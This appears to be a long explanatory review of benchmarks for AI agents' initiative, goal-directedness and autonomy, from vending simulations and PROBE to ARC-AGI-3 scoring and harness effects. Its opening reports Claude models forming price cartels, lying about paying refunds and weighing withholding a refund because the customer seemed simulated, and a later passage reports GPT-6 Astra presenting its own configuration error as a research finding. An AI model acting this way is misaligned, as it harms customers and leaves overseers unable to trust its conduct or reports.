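A score based on the bank balance rewards dishonest ways of making money, so a model that refuses to cheat may earn less than an equally capable one that is willing to. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. Agents also often recognise that they are in a simulation. Claude Fable considered withholding a refund because the customer was not real, so its conduct there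 may not show how it would treat a real customer.

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, argues that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. The related tests it lists include simulations of online shops and a supermarket, and some now trace profits and losses to particular decisions.

Even that would miss the cost of something an agent never tried. Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the Stockholm café's opening hours. The model studied the sales records and concluded that the hours were ideal because there had been no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at any other time.

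## Tests of noticing and solving problems nobody mentioned

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) presents PROBE, a benchmark that gives a model the emails, calendar entries and documents of an imaginary office worker, which contain evidence of an urgent problem. The model has to find the relevant documents, describe the problem and choose a remedy, and PROBE scores each step separately. The scores therefore show whether the model missed the problem, misunderstood it or chose the wrong remedy, which the final balance does not show when a shop run by an agent loses money.

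### An example from PROBE

One item concerns Connor Smith, a financial adviser at the accounting firm PwC. On Monday a committee will review his team's valuation of a set of bad loans. The valuation depends on data from an outside company, which sent a file for the statistics program SAS instead of an Excel spreadsheet. Three days ago Connor asked the IT department to convert the file, and he has had no reply. The model has to piece this together from several documents.

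The model also gets a list of about 25 actions that Connor could take, such as escalating an overdue support ticket, chasing a client for information or compiling a weekly market summary. Escalating the ticket looks like the right choice here. The model would also have to supply the ticket number, the reason and the date by which Connor needs an answer.

Real office files would have raised privacy problems, so Pasternak and colleagues generated 1,000 items:

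1. They took 235 professional profiles from LinkedIn and expanded each into a description of a worker's colleagues, priorities and difficulties. GPT-4.1 did most of the writing.
2. They generated an urgent problem for the worker, and a list of actions of which exactly one would solve it.
3. They generated documents containing the evidence, along with irrelevant ones of similar length. An item has 79 documents on average, with a total of about 108,000 tokens.
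4. They had GPT-5 look for telltale patterns in a sample of five items, and revised the process until it could not solve any of them that way.

Another AI model marks the answers. It gives full marks for a completely accurate description of the problem, and half marks if the essentials are right but some minor details are wrong. The wrong action scores zero, and the right action earns full or half marks depending on how many of the important details the tested model supplies. In a check of 100 answers, human markers agreed with the AI marker 81% of the time and with each other 85% of the time.

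### Where the models failed

These are some of the results:

| Model | Finding the documents (F1) | Identifying the problem | Specifying the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision (the share of the chosen documents that are relevant) and R is recall (the share of the relevant documents that the model chose). A model therefore cannot score well by choosing every document. GPT-5's precision was 0.73 and its recall was 0.59.

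Pasternak and colleagues describe the top score as 40% success, but that figure is an average mark. A model could get 40% by solving 40% of the items perfectly or by earning half marks on 80% of them. The scores also predate several generations of models, so the pattern of mistakes is now more informative than the scores themselves.

Models struggled most with diagnosis. When they misidentified the problem, they got its root cause wrong in 65% to 85% of cases. They often named the wrong person or deadline too. In Connor's case, a model might report that the data is late, when it has arrived but nobody can open it. Chasing the supplier would then seem sensible but wouldn't solve the problem.

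Models that identified the problem could usually match it to an action. Only about 10% of their remaining errors came from choosing the wrong action, and the rest came from missing or incorrect details. But PROBE makes this step easier than it would be in an office, because models choose from a list that includes the right action.

GPT-4.1-mini identified problems as well as GPT-5 did, though it listed few of the relevant documents. Pasternak and colleagues suspect that it was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. It may also have read the relevant documents without listing them, since the whole collection was in its prompt. DeepSeek-R1 received a very low mark for identification because it described problems in general terms, without the details that the marking scheme requires.

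GPT-5-mini scored about as well as GPT-5 when it had all the documents in its prompt. Pasternak and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini in three well-known agent harnesses, where it had to find documents with search tools, and its score for specifying the remedy fell to between 0.05 and 0.11.

A search tool is most useful to someone who knows what to look for. Someone has little reason to search for "SAS file" before suspecting a problem with the file. The lower scores with search are in one way more relevant to real offices, where a worker's full archive could be far too large to fit in a prompt. But they do not show that GPT-5-mini was unable to understand the evidence, because it did much better when it could read everything.

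Three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science also tried PROBE, completing 25 items each. They averaged 0.71 for identifying the problem and 0.67 for the remedy, though one scored only 0.46 for identification. Their items were only about 1,000 tokens long, because the researchers had removed the irrelevant documents and summarised the rest. We can't compare these scores with the models' results, since the shortened items left almost nothing to search for.

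### Penalising false alarms

Every PROBE item contains a problem, and the model has to report one. It never has to decide whether to speak up at all, and Pasternak and colleagues acknowledge that "figuring out when to act" remains unsolved. A full test of initiative needs to cover four outcomes:

| | Help is wanted | Help is not wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The assistant acts** | Useful help | False alarm |
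| **The assistant waits** | Missed problem | Correct restraint |

PROBE covers only cases where help is wanted. Suppose a museum's assistant checks the overnight email on 100 mornings, and there is a real problem on 10 of them.

| Assistant | Problems caught | False alarms | Score on the 10 problem mornings | F1 over all 100 mornings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always warns | 10 | 90 | 100% | 0.18 |
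| Warns selectively | 7 | 5 | 70% | 0.64 |
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A test that included only mornings with a problem would give the top score to the assistant that always warns, although nine out of ten of its warnings are false. Counting correct decisions over all 100 mornings would not work well either, because the assistant that never warns is right on 90 of them.

*PIRA-Bench* (2026) shows a system a sequence of screenshots and a profile of the user, and the system recommends tasks that the user seems to need done. Three people separately work out what the user wants in each of 100 sequences, and their consensus is the answer key. The benchmark also includes sequences with nothing useful to do and counts the tasks the system invents for them.

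The final score is the system's success at finding real tasks, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as false alarms increase. A system with a success score of 0.9 and a factor of 0.3 gets 0.27, while one with fewer false alarms, scoring 0.7 and 0.8, gets 0.56. A system that never recommends anything avoids false alarms but still gets zero, because its success score is zero.

The factor falls fastest with the first few false alarms and more slowly after that, which helps to distinguish between moderately noisy systems. But for users, later false alarms might do more damage than the first ones, since a curator could forgive two pointless warnings and stop reading after ten. *PIRA-Bench* also stops at the recommendation, so it tests restraint but not whether a system can carry out the remedy.

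Timing is also a problem, because a correct warning can come too early or too late. The scenarios in *HALO* (2026) unfold event by event, and each must include at least one point where acting would be unacceptably premature and a later point where acting for the first time would be unacceptably late. For example, an assistant would be guessing if it warned that the catalogue would be late before the printer had given a delivery date, but a first warning on the morning of the opening would come too late to help. An AI reviewer judges each point using only the evidence available by then, so hindsight should not affect the verdict.

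*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that future benchmarks also score how well an assistant waits. They would check whether an assistant that held back also kept watching, remembered the issue or passed it on to someone. For example, if the printer has not replied, an assistant that sets a reminder to check again tomorrow does better than one that forgets, although neither has acted yet. The paper gives no results for this proposal.

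*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulation lasting several days and found shortcomings across 23 combinations of model and harness. Testing different combinations is sensible, given how much the harness changed GPT-5-mini's results on PROBE.

### Whether initiative is an ability or a tendency

An operator can make an assistant speak up more often without improving its understanding. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates the probability that the user will accept its help and intervenes only when this probability is above a threshold. The threshold depends on the costs of missed help and false alarms.

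This resembles the rule of warning a curator only when the expected saving exceeds the cost of interrupting, except that an interruption now has a cost only if it is a false alarm. If help is wanted with probability p, a missed problem costs M and a false alarm costs F, the assistant should speak up when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M). With M at $45 and F at $5, the threshold is 10%. If the curator is in the middle of a speech and F is $405, the threshold rises to 90%. On ProactiveBench, a benchmark for assistants of this kind, Fu and colleagues' system had about 23% fewer false alarms than strong alternatives and an F1 about 20% higher.

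Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s partly from work on radar, offers a way to separate ability from readiness to speak up. It measures how well someone can tell real problems from harmless situations:

d′ = z(H) − z(A)

The formula d′ = z(H) − z(A) measures how well an assistant tells real problems from harmless situations. H is the share of real problems it reports, A is the share of harmless situations in which it raises an alarm, and z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An assistant that reports 84% of problems and raises alarms in 16% of harmless situations has a d′ of about 2. A second assistant that reports 50% of problems and raises alarms in only 2.3% of harmless situations has about the same d′, but it is much less ready to speak up. A third that reports 69% of problems and raises alarms in 31% of harmless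 situations catches more problems than the second, but its d′ is only about 1.

This suggests that initiative combines a capability with a propensity. DeepMind's framework excludes propensities from its ten faculties, so it would count the ability to recognise a problem but not the readiness to mention it.

The separation is not perfect, though. An assistant that never opens the calendar will have a low d′ because it lacks evidence of the clash. If it could have opened the calendar but did not, its weak propensity to look will make it seem less capable than it is.

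Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this kind of gap. They argue that performance on a task says more about capability than about goal-directedness, which concerns how willing a model is to use the capabilities it has. Their method has three steps:

1. Measure the model's skill at the separate parts of a task.
2. Work out how well it would do on the whole task if it made full use of those skills.
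3. Compare this prediction with how well it actually does.

In simplified form,

goal-directedness = (actual result − baseline) / (achievable result − baseline)

where the baseline is what a model would get without trying to pursue the goal. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from blocks, after measuring them to find out which are tallest. Random choices would give a tower of 20 cm. One model's skills would allow 60 cm, but it takes too few measurements and reaches 50 cm, so its goal-directedness is 30/40, or 75%. A weaker model whose skills allow only 40 cm reaches 40 cm and scores 100%, despite having built the shorter tower.

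One study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks in a simulated world of blocks. The tasks required gathering information, thinking carefully and carrying out a plan. Most models did worse than their measured skills would allow. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across the tasks, and prompts designed to motivate the model had only a moderate effect.

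Combining skills may itself be a skill. Someone can be good at measuring blocks and good at stacking them, yet lose track of the measurements when doing both. If the models have the same difficulty, the prediction in step 2 would be too high, and the gap would partly reflect a limited ability to combine skills, not just a lack of effort.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern that consistent failure may come from limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. The study gave an agent standard capability tests and then changed its environment in controlled ways. The agent's behaviour stayed consistent when the changes left the difficulty the same, as we would expect if it was pursuing a goal. However, irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The study also examined the model's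 internal activity for information about the goal, rather than relying on behaviour alone.

Both studies give the agent its goal, so neither measures whether it would take on a problem that nobody had assigned. They do support treating effort as separate from skill. A model that could find the clash in the museum's schedule but stops after reading one email is doing less than it can, as is one that measures too few blocks.

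### How much autonomy people allow

An agent's initiative also depends on how much its user lets it do alone, as with the approvals that OpenAI's Dots need. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined how much freedom users allow, using millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from the API that other developers use to build on its models.

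The median period of unattended work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The 99.9th percentile, which only one period in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

New users let Claude Code carry out every action without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As they gained experience, users seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

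The longest working periods grew steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concluded that better models did not fully explain the growth, and that "existing models are capable of more autonomy than they exercise in practice". Users may have come to trust the agent more or started giving it larger projects, and the software around the model may have improved.

This conclusion is plausible, but running time is indirect evidence for it. An agent can work for 45 minutes because it is handling a hard project independently, or because it is slow or stuck. Running time also depends on who is using the product. The longest periods became slightly shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests two reasons that would not mean the models had become less capable. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have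 switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

Results from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence because they include whether the work succeeded. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the company released Claude Opus 4.5 during that period, so we can't tell how well the older models would have done with fewer interventions. A direct test would give the same model the same tasks under different approval rules.

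METR's time horizon for Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours, but this measures how long the tasks take people, rather than how long the model runs. The gap between what users allow and what the model can do is therefore smaller than comparing 5.3 hours with 45 minutes suggests.

### Problems that come up during open-ended work

Researchers usually work on assigned projects, but they still have to notice when a project is going wrong. Epoch AI has tested models on this kind of work, using tasks from its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI marked the results against the standards it applies to employees.

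The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this does not mean the models could do 65% of the work, because work that meets only 65% of the standards needs revision or gets rejected.

GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that closely resembles the diagnostic failures on PROBE. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It saw the failures but presented them as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have asked why so many answers were missing and checked the settings, which GPT-6 Astra could have done without extra permission.

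Not all newer models improved. In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which leaves them little reason to look for problems in their first attempts.

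Epoch's average can understate progress because Epoch may drop a task once models can do it. It removed a basic chart-making task from the October round after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

Coming up with a new idea seems harder still. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. The agents had never seen the paper, whose technique has an AI learn from its own earlier mistakes. Their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

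In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between how AI performs on open-ended tasks and on tasks where success is easy to check. In their own tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" research papers written by leading agents. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to repeat their tests with better models and harnesses.

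The evidence for a gap is good, but rejected papers from a single round cannot show that it is growing. Open-ended performance is improving too. METR found that newer models came close to its standard for designing tests. The gap could plausibly persist, though, because developers can train a model through millions of attempts at a task if a program can check the answers. That is much harder when an expert has to read a paper and judge whether its question was worth asking.

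The harness can also keep an agent from moving beyond its first ideas. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly propose a solution, test it and use the results to choose the next experiment. Separate runs of the same agent on the same task often got stuck at quite different scores, and extra computing time did not close the gap. Each run seemed to stay close to its own early ideas.

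His remedy was to pause a run periodically and split it into several copies. Each copy kept the existing files but started with an empty chat history. After a fixed period, the agent continued from whichever copy had scored highest. Across 13 long research and engineering tasks, this change to the harness raised the same agent's average score by 66% compared with an uninterrupted run. It also beat the best of several independent runs by 44% using the same total compute.

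## ARC-AGI-3 and the discovery of unstated goals

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players start without knowing the rules or what counts as winning, and have to discover both by playing. By contrast, a model that looks for problems in an office worker's files knows roughly what the worker wants. The foundation treats the games as a test of how efficiently a system learns, an idea from its co-founder, the AI researcher François Chollet.

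### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that skill at a task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used general intelligence to learn it, whereas a chess program may be unable to learn anything else.

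He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

- Skill is how well the system ends up performing.
- Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is how far the behaviour that the task finally requires differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked during training.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with.
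- Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs 0.2 of experience and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other needs 0.5 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The full formula averages these scores over many tasks and gives more weight to tasks that people value.

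Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program, but he rejects their aim of a universal scale. He thinks somebody has to choose which tasks matter, and recommends the ones humans can do. Human intelligence is itself specialised, and he gives planning more than a few years ahead as one example of what it does badly.

Chollet's definition of intelligence does not require a system to choose its own goals. The task determines the score, and he assumes that the system (the "IS") tries to do well: "We do not attempt to model why the IS should pursue this goal."

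### From puzzles to games

Chollet's paper also introduced the first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas humans seem to be born with, about objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals. People take about five minutes per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1.

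Chollet saw a weakness in this format from the start. The puzzles supply all the evidence at once, but solving a real problem often involves trying something and learning from the result. He suggested letting test-takers request new examples and scoring test-takers on how much feedback they needed. He also proposed testing AI systems on new variants of video games that the systems' developers had never seen.

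Progress in AI gave the foundation another reason to change the format. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that developers can use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the results. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model used the correct code for converting numbers into colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This suggests the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, but not that it had memorised the answers.

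The foundation designed the games to test what it calls agentic intelligence, which has four parts:

- **Exploration:** obtaining information by acting, because the game does not volunteer it.
- **Modelling:** turning observations into a model that predicts what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting:** identifying desirable future states without instructions.
- **Planning and execution:** working out a series of actions that leads to the goal, and changing course when something unexpected happens.

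### What the player sees

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use four direction keys, another key whose effect varies, and an undo key, or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes do not help. The model's prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It contains no information about how to win.

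For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games. In one game, BP35, gravity can pull the player upwards, and clicking a green support removes it. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when the game did not respond as expected. Liu and colleagues identified 320 rules that players need to complete the 25 public games, about 13 per game.

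Each game has at least six levels. The first works as a tutorial, and later levels add new rules or combine old ones. The median successful human attempt lasted 8.1 minutes, so the games are short tasks on METR's scale, but they can take many steps. Figures in *Workspace Optimization* (2026) imply that the human baseline for 15 of the public games averages about 680 actions per game.

### New games that people can solve

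The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and be no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. If each game needed a 200-line program, for example, the games would be too similar if a joint program needed 200 lines or fewer. The designers also tried to avoid similarities with existing video games and excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

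ARC-AGI-3's designers aimed for random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed exceptions for the tutorials. In the public game LS20, random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The 25 public ones demonstrate the format. The foundation keeps the others private, using 55 to test companies' models over the internet and 55 for a prize competition. The private games are harder and share few rules with the public ones. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers, one of the designers, explains that AI companies could train their models on the private games if those leaked.

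About ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. On this basis, its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states, "Humans score 100%."

That does not mean a typical person can finish every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) were complete solutions. All ten people who played R11L finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35. A pseudonymous forum user, momom2, called the comparison between humans and AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measure to get a striking result. momom2 estimated from the paper's graphs that the average human score was between 40% and 80%. The criticism of the slogan is fair, but even 40% was far above any AI model's score at the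 time.

Some people may also have failed because they gave up. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop. The human results, like the models' results, therefore reflect propensity as well as capability.

### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took. For a completed level l, the score is

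S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²)

where a_l is the model's number of actions and h_l is the human baseline, roughly the median among first-time players who completed that level. If five people completed it, the baseline is the third-best result. An unsolved level scores 0. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score.

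Later levels have more weight. If a game has n levels and the model completes the first k, its score for the game is

E = min[(1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1 × S_1 + … + n × S_n) / (1 + … + n)]

The first term is a cap based on how many levels the model completed. The second is the weighted average of its level scores. The final result is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, and a model completes the first four:

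| Level | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 6.25% | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Unsolved | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.5 and the weights add up to 15, so the model scores 2.5/15, or 16.7%, which is below the cap of 10/15. The model completed 80% of the levels and would have scored 30% if the formula did not square the ratio.

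The foundation squares the ratio to penalise systems that try one thing after another until something works. momom2 objects that this makes the test informative mainly when a model is already close to human performance. The example supports the objection, because a reader could easily take a score of 16.7% to mean that the model had made little progress. Official runs also stop once a model has used five times the baseline on a level, so slower solutions count as failures.

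The maximum score for a level is 115%, as given in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The text of the technical paper gives the same figure, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%. According to *OPINE-World* (2026), the official scoring code squares the ratio first and then applies the cap. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, gives the same formula as *OPINE-World*. A model reaches the maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

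*Witness* (2026), a benchmark that borrows this scoring method, points out that solving one level quickly can make up for solving another slowly, but never for leaving one unsolved. If the model in the example took 8 actions on each of the first four levels and 12 on the fifth, it would score 99.8%. If it failed the fifth level, the cap would limit its score to 66.7%.

ARC Prize relaxed its scoring rules on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Until then, the baseline was the second-best human result and no level could score more than 100%. In at least one level, a player who made an unlucky early choice could no longer finish in the fewest actions, however well they played afterwards. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

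The prompt doesn't mention that extra actions lower the score. A player who knows only that the goal is to win might sensibly press every key a few times to see what happens. People received the same information, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the score partly reflects how sparing a player tends to be with actions.

This method also differs from Chollet's formula, which counts only new and relevant information as experience. Walking into the same wall fifty times would add no experience under his formula, but it counts as fifty actions in ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark therefore gives more credit for choosing informative actions, which is part of agency, but it doesn't measure priors.

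### From under 1% to beating the human baseline

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of their play and found that the models often noticed what an action did without working out how to use it. In the game CD82, Opus 4.7 learned within six steps that one key rotated a container and another applied paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container and then dip it to reproduce a target pattern.

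Winning a level did not always help a model with the next one. In the game KA59, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept using that theory and got stuck. Models also misidentified unfamiliar games as familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 wanted its difficulty to come from reasoning rather than perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. If so, the low scores in spring were weak evidence that the models planned badly.

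Performance then improved very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September that, in the harness where it did best, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The score for each level is capped, so the benchmark score does not show how far Astra was ahead. Without the cap, using half as many actions as the baseline would earn 400% on a level.

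Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it was generally about as efficient as a person. The foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even after it could solve the games.

Astra kept compact notes on each game in a shorthand it made up. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two mechanisms in a particular order. Such notes are good evidence that Astra was modelling the games and planning rather than getting lucky.

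In a separate experiment, the foundation let Astra write and run programs. For TU93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened, which might have shown Opus 4.7 that its teleportation theory was wrong. The people in the human study had no such tools, so Astra's result reflects both the model and its tools.

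Astra was efficient in its actions but expensive. The run behind the 96% figure cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Chollet noted in 2019 that one could also measure intelligence by efficiency in computation or energy, which might change how Astra compares with people.

Prior knowledge also complicates the comparison. Liu and colleagues found that people recognised a rule before it first took effect in 4% of cases, while five combinations of model and harness, none of which included Astra, did so in 7% to 11%. The models may have relied more on prior knowledge, which would count against them in Chollet's formula. However, their written reasoning also makes early guesses easier to detect than people's speech does.

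### Whether the games test goal-setting

According to the technical paper, the player must choose its goals using "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". When awarding a prize in its competition, ARC Prize (2026) said that the games reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear".

The designer of each ARC-AGI-3 game fixes its goal in advance. In a sample game that ARC Prize provides for developers, the player clicks on coloured shapes to remove them, and the code ends the level when none are left. A player who arranged the shapes into an attractive pattern would have chosen a goal but would score zero. The games therefore don't test the choice of goals, because such a test would let two players choose different goals and both succeed.

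The prompt gives the player the overall goal of winning. The player has to infer the condition for winning, and can choose only the smaller goals that lead to it, such as luring a guard away from a path. In 2025, ARC Prize made the more modest claim that an early version of the games tested whether a player could set "its own intermediate goals, even if the ultimate goal is unknown". In Miehling and colleagues' terms, the player has autonomy in means but not in ends.

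Inferring a goal is still demanding. Suppose a level ends when the player reaches a blue square after passing over three dots. The goal could have been to reach the square or to collect the dots. In the next level, a careful player might go straight to the square and skip the dots to find out which explanation is right.

Liu and colleagues recorded 57 occasions on which people had not identified a level's goal and 83 on which models had not. The models were considering at least one possible goal on 79 of the 83 occasions, but people were on only 36 of the 57. In AR25, for instance, Claude noted that the goal was unknown and considered aligning a shape with a target or fitting it into a template. People more often explored without any theory, which accounted for 41% of the actions they took at least partly to gain information, compared with 11% for the models. The data cover only successful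 attempts, so they do not show which approach works better.

The harness prompts the model for its next move on every turn, so the games do not require initiative. Chen and colleagues' oracle could play them if somebody described the screen, asked which key to press and reported what happened.

Players of the games also know when they have found the right goal, because the next level begins. A museum assistant gets no such signal, so it could spend a morning improving the catalogue's index without learning that the delivery date was the real problem.

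ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's results. Its reasons were that the benchmark has a "tightly bounded scope and format" and that the games' rules and goals are predictable and closed-ended. This is consistent with its view that any AGI should be able to solve the games, since an ability can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. But when ARC Prize published its human data, it called the data "the receipt" for its claim that AGI did not yet exist. After Astra, the human baseline no longer supports that claim. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where the winning condition would be much harder to write in advance.

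## How the software around a model changed its ARC-AGI-3 score

GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and beat the human baseline on 96% of levels in a harness that kept its private reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize also ran Astra in its standard harness, which discards that reasoning. Astra scored 62.7% there on the same games with the same reasoning effort.

### Two settings that tripled a score

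OpenAI had found a similar gap two months earlier. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's poor performance to the official harness.

The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and the short notes it had written alongside them, but not the plans and deductions behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so in a long game Sol lost its earliest moves too.

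OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With these settings, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

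A model can write far fewer tokens if it retains what it has worked out about a game. Suppose it needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning to work out the rules and 200 to choose each move. Over 100 moves, it writes 2,000 + 100 × 200 = 22,000 tokens if it retains the rules, compared with 100 × 2,200 = 220,000 if it has to work them out again before every move.

OpenAI changed both settings together and published no score for either alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Sol still scored below the average human tester, whose score OpenAI estimated at 48%. But the settings only let Sol keep more of what it had already seen and worked out, and gave it no information about the games.

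The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the official score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two scores come from different games, because ARC Prize bases official scores on its semi-private set. This matters because, in the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

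When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing memory, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
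| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
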